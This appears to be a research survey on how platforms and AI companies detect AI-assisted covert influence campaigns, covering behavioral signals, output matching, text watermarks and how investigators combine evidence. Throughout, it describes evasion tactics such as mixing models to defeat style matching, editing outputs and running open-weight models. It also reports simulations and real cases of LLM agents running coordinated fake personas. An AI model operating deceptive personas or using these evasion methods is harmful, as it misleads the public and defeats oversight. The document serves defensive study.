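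Payments and web domains are useful because they connect an account to something outside the platform. The Russian network behind the fake "International Burke Institute" paid for some of its advertisements in Guatemalan quetzales, an odd currency for a think tank that claimed to be in Israel and mainly addressed a French audience. Meta doesn't report whether the payments helped it find the network. In Taiwan, Meta used registration records to find domains imitating parcel-delivery brands before anyone had used them against people on its services. It blocked more than 10,000 of them.

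Careful operators limit all of these overlaps. The Iranian networks in Meta's report used proxy servers, and one kept separate operators and devices for each of its brands. A Russian network registered accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its personas supposedly lived. These precautions take time and money, which is probably why the largest networks tend to be careless. A campaign with 20 well-separated accounts could leave very few such links.

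A bigger problem for investigators is that campaigns increasingly get their infrastructure from suppliers. Meta thinks the Pakistani accounts came from a business in which one group creates accounts and another uses them, though it couldn't rule out a single operator. It found one Russian-linked campaign that appeared to have bought some of its profiles from account farms, and two others that had hired the same contractor. If two unrelated customers buy from one farm, their accounts may share creation dates, registration details and devices. An investigator who relied on these details would mistake the two campaigns for one. Relying on writing style would cause a different mistake, because a single campaign that used several models would look like several campaigns. Checking which accounts promote the same people or narratives could help correct both mistakes.

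### Removing clusters of accounts at scale

Google's Scalable Cluster Termination System combines these signals. Mathur and colleagues describe its two components. One looks for related accounts, using technical signals, the timing of activity and traces of generative AI tools. The other checks whether the accounts post mass-produced synthetic content. The system acts only on groups of related accounts that post such content, which protects individual creators who experiment with AI.

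A language model first writes a short text summary of each channel's video frames, audio, transcripts and upload habits, including how soon the channel posted after it was created and how quickly it uploaded. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google adapted with LoRA (a method that adds small adjustments to a model) then reads the summary and classifies the channel. The system automatically removes channels with very high scores, approves those with very low scores, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

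| Type of content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voices reading stories, such as racy ones | Remove | 95% | 83% |
| Synthetic voices reading stories | Approve | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content and nudity | Remove | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content and nudity | Approve | 88% | 95% |
| Shocking or gory content that could affect children | Approve | 72% | 95% |

Google set the removal thresholds high to avoid punishing legitimate creators, so the system missed almost a third of the sexual content. The approvals are less reassuring, because in the test data their precision for gory or shocking content was 72%, meaning that 28% of the content approved in that category should have failed.

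Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report in their abstract that the system removed 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months on a major video platform, presumably YouTube. That is only 2.6 channels per cluster, so the system mostly caught tiny groups rather than giant bot farms. The abstract also says automation saved about 83 hours of human review, half the total. If both figures cover the same six months, the remaining 83 hours come to about two seconds per channel, so nobody looked at most of the channels. The hours may, however, cover a shorter period.

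The paper reports that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. The true error rate may be higher, because a decision can be overturned only if somebody notices the mistake, and some wrongly removed creators may never have complained. The paper doesn't describe how Google checked for mistakes.

The paper also includes no test of clusters that mix models. Part of the system looks for groups of accounts that probably use the same generative tool or script, so an operator who used several tools would weaken that part, though not the signals from shared infrastructure. According to the paper, Google has little data on content from newer video generators, such as Sora and Kling, but expects to adapt quickly because small adjustments to the model need far fewer labeled examples than full retraining. Most of this work concerns spam, and a campaign with 30 carefully written personas would have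 less of the mass-produced content that the system requires before it acts.

X announced a much larger removal in August 2026. It had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). The posts blamed data centers for higher electricity bills and strain on the power grid. X suspended the accounts that broke its authenticity policy.

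Only 200 of the 200,000 accounts were posting on the topic that made the news, so that topic is very unlikely to have connected the rest. Shared infrastructure or registration details more likely connected them, but X did not publish its method. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X also gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or what the other accounts were doing. A farm that rents accounts to many customers would fit these numbers as well as a single state campaign.

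The removal mattered less to the data-center debate than its size suggests. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a Clemson University researcher found that most of the bots X had blamed for the backlash got no engagement. Finding 200,000 accounts is good evidence that X can detect bulk operations, but rather weak evidence that it can detect operations that people pay attention to.

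### What Meta's removals can show

Meta makes the strongest published claim for these methods in its August 2026 report. All the networks in the report used generative AI, and Meta says it found them through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". Meta concludes that behavioral detection remains effective.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that using AI did not keep these particular networks from being caught. Meta described about a dozen influence networks in detail, and its report would read the same whether 15 or 150 existed. If a new technique let some operators escape detection completely, their networks would not appear in the report.

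Meta did not always find the first lead itself, even for the networks it caught. It found the Burke Institute network after OpenAI shared information, and it traced one fraud network from email addresses that a group protecting older adults supplied. Behavioral evidence may have exposed the rest of each network, but Meta might not have looked without the tips.

Networks found by outsiders can be used to estimate how many a platform misses. Suppose Meta finds 30 networks in a year, outside investigators independently find 12 on Meta's services, and four are on both lists. Meta found four of the outsiders' 12, which suggests that it finds about a third of all networks and that there were about 90 (30 × 12 / 4). Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and checking how many turn up in a second catch. The estimated total is too low if some networks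 are hard for everyone to find, which seems likely here, and the method fails if the two groups share leads. Still, this estimate would be a much better measure of Meta's detection than a list of successes.

A good place to start testing Meta's claim is the September 2026 New York Times investigation, which found agent-run accounts on Facebook and Instagram. If Meta had already removed those accounts, that would be good evidence for its claim. If it learned about them from the newspaper, they would be misses that its own report can't reveal. A platform could also plant test campaigns and see which ones its staff catch, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did in their copy of Telegram, although their tests contained no device or payment records.

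Meta reports that it had not yet seen attackers use autonomous agents extensively at scale, and it describes the defenders' advantage as "real but not permanent".

### When AI agents run the accounts

So far, models have mostly written the posts while people or simple scripts decided what the accounts did. If an agent also chooses when to post and whom to answer, the account's behavior comes partly from the model. Agents with the same model and instructions might then make similar choices in similar situations, just as they write in similar ways. Using different models could make those choices more varied, which would disguise coordination in behavior as well as in style. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

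Experiments with a single group of agents suggest that such agents may be quite easy to spot if nobody tells them to hide. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of ten campaign agents and 40 organic ones for 50 rounds. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. In one version they knew only this goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in the last they met every five rounds to propose strategies, which a separate agent combined into a plan.

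| Measure | Goal only | Knew their teammates | Planned together | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to other campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Similarity of the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of their own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

If a campaign agent had re-shared posts from the other 49 agents at random, only 18% of its re-shares would have been of teammates' posts. In the first version, nobody told the agents to coordinate, but they had the same goal and could recognize each other's posts by the hashtag. Agents that knew who their teammates were were almost as effective as agents that planned together. One agent explained that it was re-sharing a post because it supported a teammate's message. Investigators already look for the same traces in campaigns run by people.

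The text result contrasts with TeleTwin, where semantic matching failed because one model wrote for all the channels. Language models ran the organic agents here too, but campaign posts were still much more alike than organic ones. The organic agents had the profiles of real Twitter users on both sides of politics, while the campaign agents all repeated one message about one candidate. The gap in similarity may therefore depend more on how varied the organic posts are than on whether AI wrote them.

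Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector, but their simulation would have made detection easier in several ways. Ten of the 50 accounts belonged to the campaign, a shared hashtag clearly linked them, and nothing in their instructions discouraged them from constantly re-sharing each other's posts. The results show how careless agents behave by default, but they are little evidence about campaigns whose operators limit how often the agents interact, as operators can also do with human staff.

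Real agents can be careless as well. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is one of the few places to observe them in large numbers. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs analyzed 228,684 posts by more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days and found coordinated campaigns that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. Timing alone would expose these campaigns. But Moltbook has no reason to treat automation as suspicious, so its users had little reason to hide it.

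Evidence is mixed on whether published detectors can identify accounts that use language models. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports 98.46% accuracy by combining text with behavior. However, combining profile, interaction and tweet data improved the results by only about 0.4%. The "behavioral" features also include the verdicts of AI-text detectors, so TRACE-Bot might flag many organic accounts as more people write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite BotSim, a simulated botnet driven by language models, on which detectors trained on traditional data lost accuracy. These studies do not test a purely behavioral detector, like that of Schneider and colleagues, on agents that try to behave like real users.

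He, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* that coordinated LLM agents could be much harder to catch, because each one might behave normally while the group pushes in one direction. They also warn that agents could leave before anyone detects them. In their simulation of an argument about abortion, 80 campaign agents tried to change the views of 200 agents representing people. When the campaign agents left after round 10, their effect had almost disappeared by round 50. When they left after round 30, a shift of 5.5 percentage points persisted.

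This simulation tests persuasion, not detection, and simulated people may be easier to persuade than real ones. A platform can also examine its records after a campaign ends, though by then it can only explain what happened. Still, the simulation suggests a practical limit on hiding. Groups of five or 20 campaign agents had no measurable effect on the 200 simulated people, and an effect began to appear only at 40 agents. In a separate test with 50 simulated people, a single agent had a large effect if everyone could see its posts. An operator who wants influence may therefore need either many accounts, which are harder to keep separate, or a few very visible ones, which usually need others to promote them.

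Automation also makes ordinary accounts look more suspicious. If people let agents post for them, reply to customers or keep up their professional profiles, round-the-clock activity and instant replies will no longer distinguish fake accounts from real ones. Investigators would then have to rely on signs that accounts share an operator, because a thousand people who use the same agent software still have their own phones, bank cards and friends.

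*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes operations in which people use AI to manage many accounts from swarms of AI agents that plan and adapt on their own. According to the paper, the components needed for swarms are already emerging, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. The agents that The New York Times described came close, since they handled every stage from opening accounts to posting.

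Even there, getting working accounts was a serious constraint. The Israeli company IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked. A more capable model might choose better replies for those accounts, but it would not by itself have made the others work.

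## What AI companies can see and share

An AI company's records of instructions and drafts can connect posts with different wording and styles if the same customer requested them. When a campaign uses models from several companies, each company holds only part of this evidence, so detecting the campaign depends heavily on what they share with each other.

### What the provider's records contain

A platform usually sees a campaign only once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see it earlier, while the operators are still planning, choosing targets and writing the material.

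Anthropic's clearest example is LKM Company, a French advertising agency. One Claude account was used to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The operator had Claude rewrite the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, so an investigator who grouped the sites by their politics would have separated them. Anthropic could see that the requests all came from one customer and specified the same output format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Outsiders could have found part of the network too, because the sites shared a hosting setup and once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

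Operators' prompts can also reveal who they are. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so three Iranian operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude. The operators repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs in their conversations. In a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a contractor in Pakistan gave ChatGPT the instructions they had received. According to OpenAI, these required every fake account to post 20 times a day. A social media platform has to infer a plan like that from the accounts' behavior.

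Suspicious instructions aren't proof of a campaign, because advertisers, novelists and researchers who simulate campaigns also ask for 50 short posts in the voices of 50 different people. To tell them apart from someone running a real campaign, an AI company usually has to find out where the text went.

### Matching drafts to published posts

Output matching means searching public posts for text that a model wrote. It works roughly like this:

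1. Collect the drafts that a suspicious customer received.
2. Search social media and news sites for the same wording.
3. Check that each matching post appeared after the draft. Otherwise the customer may have pasted in somebody else's post.
4. List the accounts that published the matches and look at what else they have done.

Anthropic found a post on X by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text exactly. Anthropic also matched Claude's text to a Sputnik Moldova Telegram post that had about 2,000 views, and found slightly different versions of some headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti. These matches helped link Russian state media to customers who had tried to hide their identities. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output came from Claude.

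Matching is more useful against fake accounts, whose connection is not public. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, the pro-Russian military channel, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts, none of which had declared a connection to Rybar. Six tweets are far too little text for model attribution, but OpenAI could tell from the shared prompt that they came from the same source.

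Accounts that post text from the same source do not necessarily have the same operator. OpenAI could not establish how the tweets reached those accounts, which also seem to have posted text from elsewhere. One had more than 600,000 followers and another had 827. The accounts might belong to one operator, or to several people who get ready-made posts from the same supplier.

Small edits can hide a match between a model's output and the published text. In the Rudnev campaign and another aimed at African countries, somebody removed the long dashes from ChatGPT's text before publishing it, which left one article garbled. An investigator can handle this by stripping punctuation from both versions before comparing them, much as Ichikawa and colleagues cleaned the posts they counted on X. Thorough rewording by another company's model is harder to handle. The company whose model wrote the original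 could search for posts with a similar meaning, but that would also turn up unrelated people writing about the same news.

### Finding posts that another model wrote

A company's records can also lead to parts of a campaign that its model did not write, so they are more useful against mixed campaigns than they would be if used only to match outputs.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the network behind the fake International Burke Institute. OpenAI matched text generated by ChatGPT to posts on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. One operator also asked ChatGPT for logos for a dozen Telegram channels and for regular summaries in Russian of the channels' posts, which revealed the channels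 to OpenAI regardless of who wrote the posts.

ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status report mentioned a newly invented hashtag. OpenAI learned of the hashtag from that report, searched for it, and found small numbers of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, many from accounts created around the same time. The posts apparently did not come from OpenAI's models.

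OpenAI can sometimes see signs of a competitor's model, too. The operator of the Africa campaign asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini and to edit a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The picture then appeared on a Facebook Page about Kenya.

Behavior can link accounts that post a company's model output to accounts that don't. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes X accounts that posted ChatGPT's text about tariffs and seemed to belong to a larger network. Other accounts in the network falsely claimed that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those complaints appeared to come from OpenAI's models, but the accounts that made them repeatedly reposted the tariff accounts. Once, both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours, and all the accounts quoting it appeared inauthentic and were created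 in late 2025. OpenAI was not a neutral investigator, since these accounts targeted it, but X seems to have suspended them independently.

The most extreme example, from October 2026, is a Russian operation that ran a fake research center in Latin America (OpenAI, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Much of the center's published work seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). A detector of AI text would have found little. Yet OpenAI rated the operation's reach at five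 on a six-point scale, the highest of any operation it had disrupted up to then.

All of this depends on the operator using a commercial model for something revealing, since an open-weight model on the operator's own machines leaves no such record. OpenAI learned that Chinese police units were experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 only because one official used ChatGPT to polish the reports.

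### How a tip exposed the Kenyan operation

The Kenyan operation that Anthropic found after a tip from OpenAI is the best published example of one AI company helping another find a campaign. Anthropic doesn't say which details OpenAI shared.

The person running the operation gave Claude the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude wrote batches of 50 tweets, each with a character count. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. In several sessions, Claude added a button that copied all the posts at once. When the same person promoted shops, every fifth post contained a link.

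On X, this would look like many people making the same point in different words, but in Anthropic's records it was one request for 50 posts. The regular batch size and the reused template were also easy to search for, and Anthropic built detectors for similar behavior.

The case is weak evidence about larger campaigns. Anthropic found that the posts did not spread beyond the fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, and a single person working from a template is probably easier to recognize than a team. The case does show that a ban at one company can be a useful lead for another.

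### How mixing models divides the evidence

How an operator divides work among models affects how much companies can learn by sharing their findings. Suppose an operator runs 30 accounts that each publish 60 posts, and uses models from three companies equally to draft them. Each company investigates and finds the published versions of a random tenth of the drafts its models wrote.

| How the operator divides the work | Accounts each company finds | Accounts that any two companies both find |
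|---|---|---|
| Each account always uses the same company's model | 10 | 0 |
| Every account uses all three companies' models equally | 26 | 23 |

In the bottom row, the accounts switch models from post to post. This makes stylometry much less effective, but it also makes the companies' lists of accounts overlap almost completely, so the companies would see at once that they were investigating the same campaign. In the top row, the lists have no accounts in common, so the companies might report three separate campaigns. They would need something else to connect the lists, such as a hashtag that all three customers had requested. A platform that received all three lists could also check whether the accounts shared devices or registration details.

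This optimistically assumes that all three companies noticed the campaign. If one of the three models was open-weight and the operator ran it on their own machines, there would be only two lists.

### What the companies exchange

Companies report sharing mostly indicators, which are details others can search for in their own records. Anthropic lists web domains, server addresses, code repositories and social media accounts. For the LKM network, it also shared an identifier in the sites' hosting setup that tied the sites to one account. Most indicators stay the same whichever model wrote the text, so another AI company can check whether one of its customers mentioned the same domain. Anthropic sends indicators to platforms, other industry partners and researchers, and shares some intelligence with authorities. OpenAI also shared information about both of its October cases with authorities.

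AI companies both receive and share leads. OpenAI began investigating the Africa campaign after a lead from Meta, which had banned the campaign's Facebook Pages. In the Burke Institute case, the lead went the other way. Of the nine influence cases in its September report, Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations for seven and outside tips for two, the Kenyan tip and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian operations. This suggests that AI companies can find many campaigns by themselves, though the count covers only campaigns that somebody caught.

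Publishing can work as well as a private tip. Anthropic's detailed public report let OpenAI recognize the actor behind its own "A2Z" case. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. The A2Z case supports her argument, but operators read these reports too, so companies have a reason to keep some methods and indicators private.

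### Privacy

Nearly all the conversations an AI company stores have nothing to do with influence campaigns, and many are more personal than public posts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete or anonymize personal data once they no longer need it, and to have a legal basis for sharing it. Preventing fraud can provide that basis. Sharing data to stop covert political campaigning is harder to justify, partly because the regulation gives extra protection to data about political opinions, which a list of suspected campaign accounts can easily reveal.

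An AI company can match posts only to outputs it still has. If a platform finds a suspicious network a year after it started, the company may have already deleted the outputs. Under some business customers' contracts, the company does not keep prompts or outputs at all.

The companies could reduce the privacy risk by sharing less. A platform could send an AI company 500 suspicious public posts, and the AI company could report only how many match text its models generated and whether those came from one customer. Nobody outside the AI company would read a prompt. A wrong answer could still do harm, because a person mistakenly flagged by one company could lose accounts at several others.

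### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a signal that a company adds to text while its model is writing. It lets the company check a text without looking through anyone's conversations. Liu and colleagues point out that this check requires a secret key.

In a common design, the key and the preceding words divide the model's vocabulary into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favors words from the "marked" half. The halves change from word to word, so readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can work out which words were marked and count them. Ordinary text should contain about 50% marked words. The test is

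z = (observed marked words − expected marked words) / standard deviation

In an unwatermarked text of n words, the expected number of marked words is n/2 and the standard deviation is √(n × 0.5 × 0.5). If a watermark raises the share of marked words from 50% to 70%, and each word is treated as independent, a 40-word post has 28 marked words on average instead of 20. The standard deviation is 3.16, so z is 8/3.16, or 2.5.

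| Text checked with one company's key | Words | Marked words | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post by that company's model | 40 | 28 | 2.5 |
| Five posts by that company's model | 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| Five posts by five companies' models, including that one | 200 | 108 | 1.1 |

A z of 2.5 would occur by chance in about 0.6% of ordinary texts. But an investigator who doesn't know which model wrote the post has to try several keys. With eight companies' keys, the chance that at least one gives a z that high is about 4.5%, just below the usual 5% limit. That estimate is less accurate for so few words, and an exact calculation gives 6.4%. At that rate, the test would flag about 64,000 of every million posts written without AI and miss about four in ten watermarked posts.

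Five posts by one model are enough to detect its watermark. Together they give a z of 5.7, which has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in ordinary text, even when eight keys are tried. If five different models wrote the posts, the investigator can't add the counts together, because each model's key detects a watermark in only one post and the other four look ordinary. Somebody who could check every post with all eight keys could combine the five weak results statistically, and the chance of getting them all from ordinary text would be well under 1%. That would be decent evidence that AI wrote the posts, but not that the accounts belong together. Even the strong result from five posts by one model identifies only the company behind the model, not the operator of the accounts.

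### Who marks text now

Anthropic has committed to watermarking the text of every Claude model launched in the EU since August 2, 2026, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the watermark applies wherever Anthropic offers Claude, not just in Europe. Customers cannot turn it off, and it covers Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Fame Systems, an IT company, notes that Google's SynthID marks AI-generated text in a similar way, and Axios reports that OpenAI has outlined similar plans. About 190 companies have committed to the same EU framework, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. Each developer will use its own watermark, so an investigator will need many keys or the cooperation of many companies.

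Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format. The code of practice that Anthropic signed is voluntary, but Article 50 is binding. The marking requirement has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that reached the EU market on or after that date. The Act's 2026 amendment gave older systems until December 2 to comply, so the requirement now covers both. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* explains that text generated before August 2 does not need a mark.

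These watermarks will probably help less with social media posts than with articles. Anthropic warns that it may not detect its watermark in text that is short, mixed with other writing or heavily reworded. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU code, says that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. If companies leave shorter texts unmarked, most single replies would have no watermark. A model might watermark a batch of 50 tweets, which is much longer than 150 words, but an investigator would have to find many of the tweets and check them together to detect the watermark.

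A watermark also reveals less about the author than it seems to. Claude marks text that it only proofread or translated, so many ordinary people's posts will carry the mark. Anthropic's watermark does not identify a person, an organization or a conversation. This protects those ordinary users, but it also means the watermark cannot link two accounts to one customer. An investigator can use it to learn which company to ask, and that company would then have to search its own records.

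A missing watermark is even weaker evidence. The post may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or someone may have reworded it. An operator who runs an open-weight model also controls the software that would add the watermark, and has no reason to add it.

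## Deciding when the evidence justifies action

An investigator who has linked a group of accounts still has to decide whether the link is strong enough to act on. Waiting leaves fake accounts running, but acting too early punishes real people. The risk to real people is easy to underestimate because campaign accounts are so rare. In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) chose four cases on Twitter in which they already knew that campaigns were active, yet campaign accounts made up much less than 1% of the accounts in each.

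### What a second signal adds

Suppose 100,000 accounts are discussing an election and 100 of them belong to a campaign. A detector finds 80% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 0.3% of the others, as semantic matching did with loud campaigns on Telegram. It flags 80 campaign accounts and about 300 organic ones, so its precision is 21%. For the hardest quiet campaign on Telegram, the detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of real channels. At that rate, precision in this example would be about 0.5%.

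The investigator then checks the flagged accounts for a second signal, such as a shared device, that appears in 70% of campaign accounts and 1% of organic accounts. The table assumes that the two signals are independent.

| What the investigator flags | Campaign accounts | Organic accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal, at 0.3% wrongly flagged | 80 | 300 | 21% |
| Second signal | 70 | 999 | 7% |
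| Both signals | 56 | 3 | 95% |
| Either signal | 94 | 1,296 | 7% |
| First signal, at 16.6% wrongly flagged | 80 | 16,583 | 0.5% |
| Both signals, with the first at 16.6% | 56 | 166 | 25% |

Two mediocre signals are stronger combined because their likelihood ratios multiply. Before any evidence, the odds that an account belongs to the campaign are about 1 to 1,000. The first signal multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.003, or 267, and the second by 0.70/0.01, or 70, which gives odds of about 19 to 1. However, requiring both signals misses 44 campaign accounts, compared with 20 when using the first signal alone.

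The 95% is fragile even when the signals are independent. If the campaign had only ten accounts, the same two checks would find five or six of them and still flag three organic ones. The 0.3% is also uncertain when applied to 100,000 accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured it on at most 195 real channels, where it amounts to less than one channel, so the rate on a large platform could easily be several times higher.

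Precision also determines how long human review takes. At ten minutes per account, one person could review the 59 accounts that show both signals in about ten hours. The 380 accounts in the top row would take 63 hours, and the 16,663 in the fifth row would take about 69 working weeks.

### Signals that fail together

Two signals are independent if an organic account that sets off one is no more likely than any other to set off the second. Real accounts often break this assumption. Suppose 200 of the 300 wrongly flagged accounts relay stories from the same few news agencies, and the second signal is shared links instead of shared devices. If half of those 200 share enough links to set off the second signal, about 100 are flagged again, along with one of the other 100 accounts. Both signals together then flag 56 campaign accounts and 101 organic ones, for a precision of 36%.

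Testing each signal separately would not reveal this problem, because the link signal could still wrongly flag only 1% of organic accounts overall, which allows for 999 mistakes.

Two signals are stronger evidence of coordination when organic accounts trigger them for different reasons. News relays resemble each other in meaning, links, hashtags and sometimes timing because they follow the same sources. People who share a phone usually do so because they live together, and few households run several news relays. Similar meaning and a shared device are therefore much stronger evidence together than similar meaning and shared links. However, outside researchers can rarely see devices, and most of what they can see depends on what people read and care about.

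*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* estimates a p-value for each pair of accounts, which is the chance that two accounts with the same amount of activity would look at least as similar if everyone picked items at random. Busier accounts look more alike by chance. Among equally active pairs, the typical chance similarity was about 0.2 for accounts that had used ten hashtags and above 0.9 for accounts that had used 500. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

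The researchers then multiplied each pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links. When they judged an account only by its most suspicious partner, this raised the average AUC from 0.63 with the strongest signal alone to 0.72. When they combined the evidence from all of an account's partners, the average was about 0.75 with or without multiplying the signals. Adding partners helped more than adding signals, which is a good reason to judge groups instead of single accounts.

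AUC ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that their signals are not independent and that overlap may reflect shared interests. The test left out about half of the campaign accounts because they had too little activity to score. Campaign accounts made up about half of the accounts tested, so the measured precision would not carry over to a real platform.

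Requiring several signals can also hide a campaign. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues describe the trade-off in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025). Accepting any one kind of joint action catches loosely coordinated groups, while requiring all of them leaves only the most tightly coordinated accounts. In *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), researchers linked users through reposts, hashtags, links, vocabulary and images. No pair of users matched on more than one of the five, so a rule requiring two signals per pair would have found nobody.

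A better rule is to require two signals from the group as a whole, not from each pair of accounts. For example, sixty accounts might push the same claim, and most of them might have been created on the same two days. Smith and colleagues built a method on this idea that looks for groups that push the same narratives and also share "flags", which are weak signs of inauthenticity such as recent creation, hyperactivity or posting through specialized software. The method learns from the data which flags matter. In tests on five campaigns from three countries, it scored 1.3 to 4.8 times as high as flags or narratives alone on a measure that combines precision and recall. It should suit campaigns that mix models, because the operator chooses the narrative and many flags don't depend on the text, but nobody appears to have tested it on such a campaign.

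### What a change of model does to each signal

The table ranks signals by how well they hold up when an operator uses several text models and changes nothing else.

| Signal | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, internet addresses and payments | Unaffected | They come from the operator, not the text |
| Account creation dates | Unaffected | They predate the posts |
| Whom the accounts promote | Unaffected | The operator chooses the targets |
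| Posting times | Unaffected | The schedule stays the same |
| Shared links | Unaffected | Rewording does not change an address |
| Signs that AI wrote the text | Mostly unaffected | Different models' text has a lot in common |
| Hashtag sequences | Weakened | Models may pick different hashtags unless the operator sets them |
| Similar meaning | Weakened | Posts from different models may match less often |
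| AI companies' records | Weakened | Each company sees only its own part |
| Watermarks | Weakened | Each company's mark needs its own key |
| Similar writing style | Mostly lost | Accounts on different models write differently |
| Copied text | Already lost | One model can reword every post |

A signal marked "unaffected" can still be unreliable, because an operator can stagger posts or leave out links without any AI. Signs of AI text are nearly useless on their own. Meta's confidence in behavioral detection depends mostly on the signals in the top few rows, which could also weaken if AI agents run the accounts.

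An investigator who suspects that a network uses several models should therefore start by looking for posts with similar meaning, which is easy to search for, and then check account creation dates, devices or payments for confirmation. Two signals from the bottom of the table make a poor combination because both could fail for the same reason.

### Organic groups that look coordinated

Most detectors measure whether accounts act together but not whether they use false identities, so they can also flag activists and grassroots groups. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) describes such groups as typically coordinated but authentic.

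A party that sends its volunteers talking points, links and hashtags every morning will probably set off several coordination signals at once. A fan group can do the same on the day its favorite singer releases a song. If some of the volunteers ask a chatbot to reword the talking points, they will look even more like an inauthentic campaign that uses AI models. But most volunteers have old accounts and friends outside the party, and they don't hide which side they are on. Investigators need this kind of evidence about identity to distinguish volunteers from an inauthentic campaign, because more evidence of coordination will not help.

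*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) tested how often a detector confuses real communities with campaigns. The study covered ten Twitter campaigns and four organic groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and randomly chosen users. Its classifier used patterns such as how many members of a group shared the same link or hashtag within a minute of each other.

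The detector's precision was 0.985 on groups it already knew. On campaigns and communities it had not seen in training, precision fell to 0.60 with one campaign for every three organic groups, and to 0.28 with one for every nine. Training on fewer campaigns may have caused part of the drop from 0.60 to 0.28, but precision falls anyway when campaigns are rarer.

The researchers examined the ten days that the classifier most often got wrong and could explain three of them. Congress was reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address on one and to a declaration of national emergency on another, and Parliament was marking Remembrance Sunday on the third. Hundreds of politicians posted about the same event on each of these days, as politicians normally do.

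### Documented mistakes

On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which organizes protests against President Trump, during a national day of action. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get in for several more hours, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, it said its security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts.

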